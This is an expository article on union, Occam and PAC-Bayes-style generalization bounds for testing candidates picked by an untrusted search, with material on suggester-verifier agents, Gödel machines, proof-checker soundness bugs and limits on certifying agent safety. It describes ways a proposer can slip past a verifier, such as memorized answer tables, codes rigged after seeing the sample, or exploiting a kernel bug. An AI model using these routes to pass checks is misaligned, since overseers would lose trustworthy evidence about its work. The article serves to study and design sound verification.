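# Occam, Union and PAC-Bayes Bounds When a Search Process Chooses What Is Tested

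## Testing a proposal that was selected by search

Generalization bounds, which come from statistical learning theory, limit how far an object's performance on a sample of data can differ from its performance on new data from the same source. They matter most when someone has used the sample to choose the object. Suppose one company tries ten thousand versions of a program on a set of test cases and ships the one that scores best, while another writes one version and tests it once. Even if the two scores are equal, the first company has weaker evidence that its program works. Union bounds, Occam bounds and PAC-Bayes bounds quantify this difference by adding a penalty to the measured error rate. The three types differ in what the penalty measures.

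A proposer is a search process, human or machine, that produces and selects candidates. A candidate can be an action, a program, a prompt, a model, or a change to the proposer's own code. A verifier is a trusted check that accepts or rejects each candidate. Nobody has to trust the proposer, so all the assurance must come from the verifier. The failure to guard against is false acceptance, where the verifier accepts a candidate that does not meet the stated requirement.

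### Verifiers that check proofs

Agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an artificial agent could reason about itself and its successors, supplies a clean version of this setting. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent with a "suggester-verifier" architecture. The agent starts with a fallback policy, a simple rule that gives a default action for every observation ("do nothing" would serve). After the agent makes an observation o, an intelligent but not fully trusted component, the suggester, returns either an error or an action a together with a formal proof that

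EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback action),

where EU is expected utility. The proof must use a fixed formal theory such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The agent checks the proof. If it is valid, the agent takes action a, and in every other case it takes the fallback action. Anyone who believes the theory's theorems must then believe that the agent never does worse, in expectation, than its fallback. A poor suggester makes improvements rare, but it cannot make the guarantee false.

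The design closely resembles the older Gödel machine. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, specifies a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites. Its initial software holds axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the utility function and the software itself. A proof searcher generates pairs of a replacement program and a candidate proof. It stops when it has proved that running the replacement now yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is, and the program makes the rewrite only then. Leaving the code as it is would include continuing to search, so the proof already accounts for better rewrites that the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that, if the axioms are consistent, each accepted change is globally optimal relative to the initial search strategy.

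Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, describes a recent version of the same pattern, in which a person, a language model or a search procedure makes a proposal and a small trusted "gate" checks the evidence for it. In one example, the proposals are changes to a running interpreter for a programming language. One change makes a number in function position multiply its arguments, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24 while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate accepts this change because it comes with a machine-checked proof that it preserves existing behavior. Another change would double every numeric result, and the gate rejects it because no such proof exists.

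### Why search costs a proof checker nothing

A proof checker is sound if it accepts only proofs of true statements. This guarantee holds for every candidate proof, regardless of how the proposer found it, how many others it submitted or discarded first, or whether it studied the checker beforehand. Proof assistants in the tradition of Edinburgh LCF, a system of the 1970s and 1980s, build this property into their software. *50 years of proof assistants* explains that only a small kernel of code can create an object of type "theorem", so whatever procedures a user writes around the kernel, every theorem they produce comes from valid inferences.

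A statistical test lacks this property. Suppose a test wrongly accepts a worthless candidate 5% of the time and is run on fresh data for each candidate. After 20 worthless candidates, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. After 100, it is above 99%. This requires no intent from the proposer, only that it keep submitting candidates and keep the ones that pass.

Even when a proof checker's theory is sound, the soundness of its implementation is an assumption. The release notes of Lean (2026), a widely used proof assistant, describe a kernel bug that let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted, including a false one. The developers fixed it on July 28. Six days earlier they had fixed a different soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). The developers' *postmortem for lean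 kernel soundness bug 14576* attributes the July 28 bug to the implementation and finds no hole in Lean's underlying theory. So a search can also get a false proof past a proof checker, but only by finding a defect, and repairing that defect removes it for all candidates. A random test has an error rate even when it is implemented correctly, so no repair can remove it.

### Reasons to give up proof

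With such an advantage on the side of proof, the case for testing rests on how often proofs are out of reach.

The most common obstacle to a proof is the lack of a model. A theorem about expected utility needs axioms that describe where the uncertainty comes from, whereas a test needs only samples. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) says the practical difficulty with Schmidhuber's design is that nobody has the required model or proof for a change to a complex learning system, and it substitutes a statistical certificate. Fallenstein and Soares also concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical environment, though a natural one for reasoning about source code. Their report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Vingean Reflection* (2015), calls it unlikely that real agents would base their behavior entirely on formal proofs.

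Self-modification adds a logical obstacle. Suppose an agent that relies on theory T wants to build a successor that also relies on T. To approve the successor, the agent would like to prove in T that whatever T proves is true. For the statement 0 = 1, this principle is equivalent to "T is consistent", which T can prove only if T is inconsistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle. It prevents an agent using ZFC from justifying even obviously safe rewrites this way. In one workaround they discuss, each successor uses a weaker theory than its predecessor, but an agent that starts seven levels up can justify only seven rewrites. A more promising construction allows an indefinite sequence of rewrites for a restricted class of statements.

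Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, also prove a general limit on certification. They consider agents that ask a computer to run programs, some of which are dangerous. They define a certification method as any procedure that approves only safe agents; it may run forever on agents it does not approve. Every such method fails to approve some safe agent. The proof uses an agent that contains its own description and the method's code. At each step, the agent runs the method on itself for longer than before. If the method has approved it by then, the agent requests a dangerous program; otherwise it requests a harmless one. Approval would make the agent dangerous, and the method never approves a dangerous agent, so it never approves this one. The agent therefore always requests the harmless program and is safe.

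That agent is contrived, and the theorem does not imply that ordinary useful agents lack proofs. Real systems also have bounded memory and running time, which makes safety decidable in principle. But Franco and Gershenson show that the bounded problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, so a fast general method is very unlikely. Schmidhuber accepts the corresponding loss in his Gödel machine, which must ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove, including those whose proofs need more time or space than it has.

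A proof is still preferable to a test where one is available, and proofs about software are becoming easier to produce. In *Lean*, a talk at the University of Washington, De Moura (2026) reports that a general-purpose AI translated the compression library zlib into Lean, got the translation to pass the test suite, and then proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. The theorem covers every input below one gibibyte (1,024³ bytes) at every compression level, whereas the test suite covers only the inputs someone wrote down. Such a proof is possible because "returns the original" is an exact requirement and the program's source code is fully known. No comparable theorem is in sight for "answers customers' questions correctly", so the verifier for that requirement has to be a test.

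### Risk, confidence and Hoeffding's inequality

Let h be a candidate and z a test case. A loss function assigns to the pair a number ℓ(h, z) between 0 and 1: in the simplest case 0 for a correct output and 1 for an error, with values in between for partial failures. Test cases come from some distribution D, which may be unknown. The true risk of h is its expected loss on a case from D:

R(h) = E[ℓ(h, z)].

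Nobody observes the true risk directly. What the verifier has is a sample of n cases z₁, …, zₙ, drawn independently, which means that each comes from D and none affects the others. The empirical risk is the average loss on that sample:

R̂(h) = (1/n) · (ℓ(h, z₁) + … + ℓ(h, zₙ)).

Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the empirical risk flatters the candidate. For a fixed h and any ε > 0,

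P[ R(h) > R̂(h) + ε ] ≤ exp(−2nε²).

Lecture notes from MIT state this one-sided form for error rates. Course slides from the University of Washington (2025) give the two-sided version, with an extra factor of 2, for averages of any independent quantities between 0 and 1.

Call the acceptable chance of failure δ, the confidence parameter. Setting exp(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving for ε turns the inequality into a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample,

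R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.039, so a candidate that fails on 10% of the sample has a true risk of at most 13.9%. Reducing δ to 0.001 raises the margin only to 0.059, because δ enters through a logarithm. The margin is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times the data. It does not depend on the distribution D or the candidate's complexity, so a network with a billion parameters gets the same margin as a rule with one parameter.

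δ is a probability over samples, not the probability that the candidate is bad. If many people each drew their own sample and applied the formula to the same h, on average at most a fraction δ of them would get a false bound.

The candidate must be fixed before the data are drawn, as in lecture slides from Georgia Tech, where it is called a hypothesis. It can still come from an enormous search, provided the search used other data and had no information about this sample. In *Is Learning Feasible?*, a lecture at Caltech, Abu-Mostafa (2012) calls this situation verification of a hypothesis rather than learning, because learning requires a choice among many hypotheses.

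Without the condition, the guarantee may not hold for the selected candidate. A sample is misleading for h if the true risk of h exceeds its empirical risk by more than the margin. By Hoeffding's inequality, the misleading samples for any one candidate have total probability at most δ. But different candidates have different misleading samples, so a proposer that knows the sample, or only the scores on it, can end up with a candidate for which that sample is misleading. Picking the candidate with the lowest empirical risk makes this more likely, because a low score reflects luck as well as quality. A verifier facing a search therefore needs a bound that probably holds for all candidates at once, which is a stronger guarantee than one that probably holds for each candidate separately. The two guarantees are equivalent for a sound proof checker, because no candidate has any misleading cases.

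### A thousand fair coins

Abu-Mostafa uses coins to illustrate the problem. Each coin is a candidate and each tail is an error, so a fair coin has a true risk of 0.5. If one fair coin is tossed ten times, the chance that all ten tosses are heads, for an empirical risk of zero, is 1/1,024, or about 0.1%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser upper bound of e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. Someone who picks a coin in advance and then sees ten heads has good reason to suspect that it is biased.

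Now toss 1,000 fair coins ten times each and pick the best. The chance that at least one of them shows ten heads is

1 − (1 − 1/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 62.4%.

If the threshold is nine heads in ten tosses, the probability that at least one coin reaches it is above 99.99%. Each coin's test was valid on its own. The error was to choose a coin by its result and then judge that result as though the coin had been chosen beforehand.

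A real effect may not stand out either. If one of the fair coins is replaced with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the biased coin shows ten heads with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 35%. The 999 fair coins produce 0.98 perfect records on average, nearly three times as many as the biased coin.

Tossing the winning coin again would solve much of the problem, because the coin is chosen before the new tosses. Wu and colleagues build this remedy into a self-improving system, but it uses up new data at every round. The alternative is to keep the old tosses and correct for the selection.

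### What a penalty could count

In the coin example the obvious measures of selection agree. There were 1,000 candidates to test and 1,000 possible winners. Naming the winner takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and the winner's identity carries at most log₂ 1,000, or just under 10 bits, of information about the tosses. In a real search they can be very far apart, and one might charge for any of them:

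- The number of candidates tested. This works when the proposer commits to a list beforehand. It fails badly if the proposer can read the test cases: it can write a single lookup table that holds the right answers to those cases and nothing else, submit it, and pay for one candidate.
- The number of candidates reachable, meaning every candidate the proposer could have output on some possible test sample. The lookup table now costs a great deal, since a different sample would have produced a different table. But so does everything else that a flexible proposer submits, because the count includes candidates it would almost never produce.
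- The number of bits in the winner's description, in a code that someone fixed before seeing the sample. A short program is cheap even when it comes from a huge space, while the table has to pay for the answers it stores.
- The information the search drew from the test. A proposer that got back a single pass-or-fail answer has learned at most one bit about the sample, however many programs it could have written. If it uses earlier results to choose later candidates, the bits add up over the whole exchange.

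## Union bounds: charging for the number of candidates

We can extend Hoeffding's guarantee from one candidate to every candidate on a list at once using only the union bound. Under this bound, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their individual probabilities.

### From one candidate to a list

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives the standard proof. Suppose the proposer fixes M candidates, h₁ to h_M, before anyone draws the sample. For each candidate, let Bᵢ be the event that its empirical risk misses its true risk by more than ε, in either direction. The two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives

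P[Bᵢ] ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

By the union bound, the chance that this happens to at least one candidate on the list is at most M times as large:

P[B₁ or B₂ or … or B_M] ≤ 2M exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the result. With probability at least 1 − δ, all M candidates satisfy

|R(hᵢ) − R̂(hᵢ)| ≤ √( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) ).

The proof doesn't depend on how the winner is chosen, so once the proposer has committed to the list, it can use the sample however it likes to choose from it. Choosing the candidate with the lowest empirical risk is close to the best it can do. That candidate's true risk is at most one margin above its empirical risk. Its empirical risk is no higher than that of the candidate with the lowest true risk, whose empirical risk is at most one margin above its true risk. The chosen candidate's true risk is therefore at most two margins above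 the lowest on the list.

A verifier usually needs to guard only against scores that are too good, in which case it can drop the 2 inside the logarithm. The result is the single-candidate formula with δ/M in place of δ. Statisticians call this equal division of the error allowance the Bonferroni correction. The shares can be unequal as long as they add up to δ, and Occam bounds give some candidates larger shares than others.

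### Winners with few errors or none

If each test case is simply right or wrong and the winner got all of them right, a different argument gives a smaller penalty. A candidate with true risk above ε gets through n independent cases without an error with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). By the union bound, the chance that any such candidate on the list has a perfect score is at most M·e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate with a perfect score satisfies

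R(h) ≤ ( ln M + ln(1/δ) ) / n.

Zhao states the result for lists that contain a perfect candidate, but the proof only requires the winner to have a perfect score. The penalty shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n because the proof only has to rule out a bad candidate succeeding n times in a row by chance, without estimating any candidate's risk.

Most winners make a few errors, and for them there are bounds in between. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance that a loss between 0 and 1 can have, which is 0.25. A candidate that errs on 3% of cases has a variance of only about 0.03. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) compares bounds for a classifier that answers only when its confidence exceeds some threshold, where the candidates are K possible thresholds. One of them, the empirical Bernstein bound, replaces the worst-case variance with the measured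 variance V̂:

√( 2V̂ · ln(3K/δ) / n ) + 3 ln(3K/δ) / n.

For 100 thresholds, 10,000 test cases, δ = 0.05 and a 3% error rate, this comes to about 1.0 percentage point, compared with 1.9 from Hoeffding's inequality with the Bonferroni correction.

### What a long list costs

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the penalties for lists of different lengths are as follows.

| Candidates (M) | Margin at any score | Highest true risk after a perfect score |
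|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 points | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 0.10% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 points | 0.17% |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 18.7 points | 7.0% |

On the same test set, the margin for a million candidates is little more than twice the margin for one, because the chance of a misleading sample falls exponentially as the test set grows. Doubling the list halves each candidate's share of δ, and a fixed number of extra test cases is enough to halve each candidate's chance of misleading the verifier. Holding the margin at 3 points takes 385 extra test cases for each doubling, whether the list grows from one candidate to two or from one million to two million.

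The logarithm helps less when the candidates are programs or prompts, because each additional bit of length doubles the number of candidates. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible files of 125 bytes. At about 7,200 bits, the margin in this example reaches 50 points, the error rate of answering yes-or-no questions by coin toss. At about 28,850 bits, or 3.6 kilobytes, it reaches 100 points, and the bound is vacuous even for a perfect score.

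Some of this weakness is unavoidable. A list of 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ candidates can include one for every possible pattern of answers to 10,000 yes-or-no questions. One of them will then score perfectly whatever the right answers are, so a perfect score is no evidence of anything. The no-error argument gives the correct result here if one keeps (1 − ε)ⁿ instead of rounding it up to e^(−εn). The bound becomes 1 − (δ/M)^(1/n), which is 50% for this M.

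### Tested candidates and reachable candidates

If the proposer writes its list before it has any information about the sample, M is the length of the list, however large the space it came from. For example, *StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) tested 24 language-model configurations: six models, each with two system prompts and two settings for random sampling. Any number of other prompts were possible, but the correction is for 24 because those configurations were fixed beforehand.

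If the proposer instead reads the sample first and then submits a single prompt, the sum has to include every prompt it could have written. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) count at most V^(B+1) prompts of up to B tokens, where V is the number of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) in the vocabulary. For V = 100,000 and the same 10,000 test cases, a 32-token limit gives a margin of 13.8 points, and the bound becomes vacuous at roughly 1,735 tokens. For fifty prompts written in advance, the margin would be 1.9 points whatever their length.

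Many searches fall between these cases. The proposer never reads the test cases, but it sees each candidate's score before it writes the next one. Different scores can lead it to write different candidates, so the candidates it could have written far outnumber the ones it tests. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that, in the worst case, the test set size needed for k accurate answers grows as √k for such a proposer, compared with log k for a list fixed in advance.

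### Step-down testing

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when several candidates on the list are good, because it gives every candidate a share of the error allowance even though only bad candidates can be falsely accepted.

Holm's step-down procedure recovers part of that waste. The verifier computes a p-value for each candidate, which is the chance that a candidate just bad enough to deserve rejection would do at least this well on the sample. It sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with δ/K, the second with δ/(K − 1), the third with δ/(K − 2), and so on. It accepts candidates in this order until a p-value exceeds its threshold, then stops.

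To see why this is safe, suppose the list contains m bad candidates. When the procedure makes its first false acceptance, all m are still in the queue, so the threshold is at most δ/m. A false acceptance therefore requires at least one bad candidate to have a p-value of δ/m or less. By the union bound over those m candidates, the chance of this is at most δ. The argument holds for any dependence among the candidates' errors.

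Shihab and colleagues used Holm's procedure to test a proposed floor for each of 24 configurations. A floor is a score that no more than about 10% of a configuration's answers fall below. They proposed the floors from 4,000 prompts and tested them on 2,500 fresh ones. In their worked example with δ = 0.05, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/24 = 0.00208, and nine configurations pass. The tenth-smallest p-value, 0.00289, fails that threshold but passes Holm's tenth threshold, 0.05/15 = 0.00333. This tenth configuration had the highest floor of all those that passed, so switching to Holm's procedure changed which configuration ranked best. Over 500 repetitions, Holm's procedure certified 10.8 configurations on average, against 7.4 with Bonferroni, and the best certified floor rose by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The scores came from a panel of language-model judges, and the guarantee covers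 only those scores, not actual safety.

The gain would be much smaller for a search that produces a million candidates of which a handful are good. Both procedures apply the same threshold to the first candidate tested, and Holm's threshold has only doubled by the time half the candidates have passed.

### Candidates that fail on the same cases

The union bound is also loose when candidates resemble each other. If a sample misleads the verifier about two candidates, the sum counts that sample twice. For a list of a million copies of one program, the bound adds a million terms, although the probability of failure is the same as for a single copy. When the candidates err independently and the total failure probability is small, the double counting is negligible and the union bound is almost exact.

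*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured how similar 66 ImageNet image classifiers are. Two models "agree" on an image if both are right or both are wrong. On average, pairs agreed on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. The paper then calculated how many models, listed in advance, could be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images while keeping every measured accuracy within 1 point of the truth with 95% probability. For models with an accuracy of 75.6%, the ordinary union bound allows 257,397. A refined version allows about four times as many because, for each model after the first, it counts only the samples that mislead the verifier about that model without misleading it nearly as much about the first.

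Mania and colleagues get a much larger number, 10⁸, by assuming that some images are easy for every model and that the models err independently on the rest. Real models also share errors on the hard images. All 66 models were wrong on 4.7% of the test images, and Mania and colleagues think these shared errors probably make the true number higher still.

These multiples make little difference to the margin, because the number of models affects it only through a logarithm. By a normal approximation, testing four times as many models under the ordinary union bound would have widened the margin from 1 point to about 1.05, and testing 10⁸ models would have widened it to about 1.2. The choice of inequality matters more. Exact binomial probabilities give the figure of 257,397 models, whereas Hoeffding's inequality would have allowed only 550.

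There is some evidence that language models resemble each other too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choices, and the more accurate models agreed more. What matters for the union bound is whether models fail on the same questions, which this agreement rate doesn't measure, but it suggests that their errors have common causes.

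Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much higher a model's test score is when the model is picked on the test set rather than on separate validation data. They trained 36,000 models with randomly drawn training settings, in groups of 30, and picked a winner from each group both ways. On the image benchmark CIFAR-10, picking on the test set raised the score by 0.08 to 0.18 points on average, depending on the type of network. On MRPC, a small data set for detecting paraphrases, it raised the score by 1.0 to 1.6 points. By comparison, going from one candidate to 30 adds about 0.5 points to the union bound's margin with 10,000 test cases.

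This is partly because one configuration was often best on both sets of data, and in nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs the two rules picked the same one. The measured results are averages for a random search that did not try to exploit the test set, while the union bound has to cover an unlucky sample and any way of choosing from the list. The small measured effect is reassuring about ordinary tuning, but it does not justify dropping the penalty when the proposer is untrusted.

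### Infinitely many candidates

A rule such as "flag every transaction above t dollars" has a candidate for every real number t, so M is infinite and the union bound gives no finite margin. But on a sample of n transactions, moving t changes which ones are flagged only when t crosses one of their amounts, so the candidates produce at most n + 1 different patterns of flags.

The growth function G(n) generalizes this count. It is the largest number of different patterns of yes-or-no answers that a class of candidates can produce on n cases. A class shatters a set of cases if it can produce every possible pattern on them, and its VC dimension d, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that it shatters. Straight lines that divide a plane into a "yes" side and a "no" side can shatter three points but never four, so their VC dimension is 3. With p input variables instead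 of two, the dimension is p + 1. According to the Sauer–Shelah lemma, once n exceeds d,

G(n) ≤ (en/d)^d,

where e ≈ 2.718. The number of patterns then grows only as a power of n, and its logarithm is small compared with n.

We cannot simply replace M with G(n), because the union bound requires a list that does not depend on the sample, and the patterns do. The proof therefore introduces an imaginary second sample of n cases, called a ghost sample. If a candidate's score on the real sample is far from its true risk, its scores on the two samples will probably differ. The proof then fixes all 2n cases, pairs them up, and uses a coin toss to decide which case in each pair belongs to which sample. Candidates that give the same answers on the 2n cases are interchangeable, so there are at most G(2n) patterns to consider. These patterns do not depend on the coin tosses, so the union bound applies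 to them.

*When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) uses a version of the resulting bound with explicit constants, in which the margin is

√( (8/n) · [ d · ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ) ] ).

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the VC bound gives a margin of 28 points for a linear classifier with 10 input variables, and it is vacuous for 227 or more variables. A computer that stores each of the classifier's 11 numbers in 32 bits can represent at most 2³⁵² classifiers, for which the ordinary union bound gives a smaller margin of 11 points. The VC bound has the advantage of not depending on how precisely the computer stores numbers.

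The VC dimension can be very different from the number of parameters. Zhao gives the example of the rule "answer yes if sin(ax) is positive", which has only one parameter, a, but infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough oscillation can match any pattern of answers on suitably chosen points. For neural networks whose units output only a sign, the VC dimension is at most of order p·log p, where p is the number of parameters. An error bound based on this dimension is informative only when there are at least about as many test cases as parameters, and modern networks often have far more parameters than test cases.

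If a proposer can output any program, its reachable space has infinite VC dimension, because every table of answers can be stored in some program. The same can happen with an agent that rewrites its own learning procedure. When the VC dimension is infinite, a bound that treats all candidates alike gives no useful guarantee at any sample size.

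## Occam bounds: charging for description length

A proposer that can write any program has infinitely many candidates, so a verifier cannot give each an equal share of the error allowance δ. Occam bounds instead use unequal shares, usually larger for candidates with shorter descriptions.

### Unequal shares of the error allowance

Before anyone draws the sample, the verifier assigns each candidate h a weight p(h) greater than zero. The weights must add up to at most 1. Candidate h then receives the share δ·p(h). By Hoeffding's inequality, with this share in place of δ, the chance that the true risk of h exceeds its empirical risk by more than

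√( (ln(1/p(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

is at most δ·p(h). The union bound adds these chances over all candidates, and the total is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln(1/p(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

*Introduction to Machine Learning*, a lecture by Shalev-Shwartz at the Hebrew University, gives this proof and applies it to the class of all Python programs. The class can be infinite because infinitely many weights can have a finite sum, as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … does. With M candidates of weight 1/M each, the formula reduces to the Bonferroni correction. In general, a candidate with a weight of one in a million gets the same penalty as it would on a list of a million equally weighted candidates, however many other candidates exist.

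The argument for perfect scores changes in the same way. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate without an error on the sample satisfies

R(h) ≤ 1 − (δ·p(h))^(1/n).

### Turning code lengths into weights

The verifier now needs to assign weights to infinitely many programs, and can do so with a code. A code gives each program its own string of bits, called a codeword. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 form a prefix code, but 0 and 01 do not, because 0 is the beginning of 01, so someone who has read a 0 cannot tell whether the codeword is complete.

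Kraft's inequality states that if |h| is the length of the codeword for h in a prefix code, then

Σ 2^(−|h|) ≤ 1.

To prove it, we can toss a fair coin repeatedly, writing 0 for heads and 1 for tails, and stop as soon as the string is a codeword. The chance of stopping at a particular codeword of length |h| is 2^(−|h|), because no shorter codeword can end the process first. These are chances of different outcomes, so they add up to at most 1. The verifier can therefore set p(h) = 2^(−|h|), and ln(1/p(h)) becomes |h|·ln 2, or about 0.69 per bit.

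Ordinary computer files do not form a prefix code. There are 2^L files of L bits, so if each has weight 2^(−L), the files of any single length already have a total weight of 1, which leaves none for files of other lengths. The usual fix is to end each file with a reserved marker or begin it with a header that gives its length. Either adds a few bits.

With n = 2,000 test cases and δ = 0.05, the bounds are as follows.

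| Description length | Margin at any score | Highest true risk after a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 6.5 points | 0.8% |
| 100 bits | 13.4 points | 3.6% |
| 400 bits | 26.5 points | 13.1% |
| 2,000 bits | 58.9 points | 50.1% |

At one byte per character, a 400-bit program has 49 characters and an end marker. The margin reaches 100 points at about 5,770 bits, or 721 bytes. A better code, such as a file compressor or a language model that gives short codewords to likely text, can encode typical programs in far fewer bits than their source text takes.

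The last row is for a table of memorized answers. Storing the answers to 2,000 yes-or-no questions takes about 2,000 bits, so a perfect score guarantees only that the table does no worse than a coin toss. As with a fixed list, the bound holds even if the proposer reads the test cases first.

A verifier can also use the bound to choose between candidates. Suppose a 20-bit candidate fails on 12% of the sample and a 400-bit one on 2%. The bounds are 18.5% and 28.5%, so the short candidate has the better guarantee even though it fails more often on the sample. Choosing the candidate with the lowest bound is a form of the minimum description length rule. Structural risk minimization extends the idea to classes of candidates. The verifier gives each class a weight, and a candidate's penalty depends on the weight and VC dimension of its class.

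Shalev-Shwartz explains that Occam bounds can be useful even for a class of infinite VC dimension, such as all Python programs, because the required sample size can depend on the candidate. Each additional bit of description length requires as many extra test cases as doubling a fixed list of candidates. Every program therefore has a useful guarantee at some sample size, but longer programs need larger samples.

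### The theorem of 1987

The link between short descriptions and learning goes back to *Occam's Razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1987). The paper uses Leslie Valiant's "probably approximately correct" (PAC) model of learning, in which an unknown rule labels every case correctly. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must return a rule whose true risk is at most ε. The number of cases and the running time may grow only polynomially as the problem gets harder.

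Let ℓ be the number of bits in the shortest description of the unknown rule. An Occam algorithm takes n labeled cases and returns, in polynomial time, a rule that agrees with all n labels and has a description of at most ℓ^c·n^α bits, where c ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ α < 1 are constants. Every Occam algorithm is provably a PAC learner.

The proof again uses the union bound. Fewer than 2^(ℓ^c·n^α + 1) descriptions are short enough for the algorithm to return. A rule with true risk above ε agrees with all n labels with probability at most e^(−εn). So the chance that any such rule is both short enough and in full agreement with the sample is at most

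2^(ℓ^c·n^α + 1) · e^(−εn).

Because α is below 1, εn eventually outgrows ℓ^c·n^α. The product is at most δ once n is at least the larger of (2/ε)·ln(2/δ) and (2 ln 2 · ℓ^c/ε)^(1/(1−α)).

Kearns and Vazirani (1994) point out in *Occam's Razor*, their textbook chapter on the theorem, that the required sample grows without limit as α approaches 1. Suppose ℓ = 100, c = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. An algorithm with α = 0, which never returns a description longer than 100 bits, needs 1,386 cases, while one with α = 1/2 needs about 1.9 million. If α could equal 1, the algorithm could store the labels.

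The definition allows this slack because finding the shortest rule that fits the data is NP-hard for some classes, so no efficient method is known and probably none exists. Kearns and Vazirani give an example in which a longer rule is easy to find. Suppose cases have 1,000 yes-or-no attributes, and the correct answer is "yes" exactly when three particular attributes have particular values. There are 2,000 possible conditions on a single attribute. An algorithm first discards every condition that some "yes" case violates. From the rest, it repeatedly picks the condition that excludes the most remaining "no" cases. The three correct conditions together exclude all the "no" cases, so each pick excludes at least a third of those that remain. With 2,000 cases, none of the "no" cases can remain after 19 picks.

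Naming a condition takes 11 bits and giving the number of conditions takes another 5, so the rule needs at most 214 bits. With δ = 0.05, its true risk is at most 7.3%. The correct rule needs only 38 bits and would have a bound of 1.5%, but finding the smallest set of conditions is NP-hard. Weighting all 3¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of conditions equally would give a bound of 42%.

Board and Pitt proved a partial converse in 1990. A PAC-learnable class has an Occam algorithm if it is closed under exception lists, meaning that any rule in the class with a list of exceptions attached is still in the class. The algorithm runs the learner and then lists the few cases that its rule gets wrong. In their version, the length of the resulting rule depended on δ. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) removed this dependence. For these classes, then, efficient learning always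 makes it possible to compress the labels.

### The code must come before the sample

The bound requires the verifier to fix the code independently of the sample. To see why, suppose a search returns a large table that holds the answers to the 2,000 test questions. Someone then defines a new code in which the bit 0 stands for this table and every other program gets a 1 followed by its old codeword. This is a valid prefix code, so it satisfies Kraft's inequality. The table now has a description length of one bit, which gives it a margin of 3.0 points.

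The arithmetic is correct, but the guarantee is false because on a different sample the search would have returned a different table, which would have received the one-bit codeword instead. Each table the search could return therefore gets a failure probability of δ/2. If there are a million such tables, these probabilities add up to 500,000·δ, and the union bound gives no useful guarantee.

Sterkenburg (2025), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, discusses a version of this trick that philosophers call the subfamily problem. After seeing the data, one can construct a class that contains only a hypothesis that fits them perfectly, and this class is as simple as a class can be. Sterkenburg answers that the guarantees concern probabilities before sampling, relative to a choice also made before sampling. Nothing before sampling made it likely that this particular hypothesis would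 fit.

The same problem is harder to notice when the code is a programming language whose standard library gained a function after its developers studied the test, or a compressor whose built-in dictionary contains the test answers. A description can then be short because the code already contains information about the sample, and that information is not included in the description length.

A verifier can fix 1,024 codes in advance and pick the best one after seeing the sample, provided that each description begins with 10 bits that identify the code. A 20-bit candidate then counts as 30 bits, and its margin rises from 6.5 to 7.7 points.

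Otherwise any code is allowed, but the choice matters a great deal. Translating a program from one language to another adds at most the length of an interpreter, a fixed number of bits. This constant can be too large to ignore, although theorists often treat it as negligible. With 2,000 test cases, the margin reaches 100 percentage points at 5,770 bits, and an interpreter for a practical language can easily be longer than that.

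### Scarcity or simplicity

Since a different code can make a long program short, it is unclear whether simplicity has anything to do with the result. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), accepts the theorem but rejects the usual interpretation, arguing that simplicity is irrelevant. The proof works because there are few short strings. A search restricted to any other equally small set of rules would get the same guarantee, even if every rule were long and complicated.

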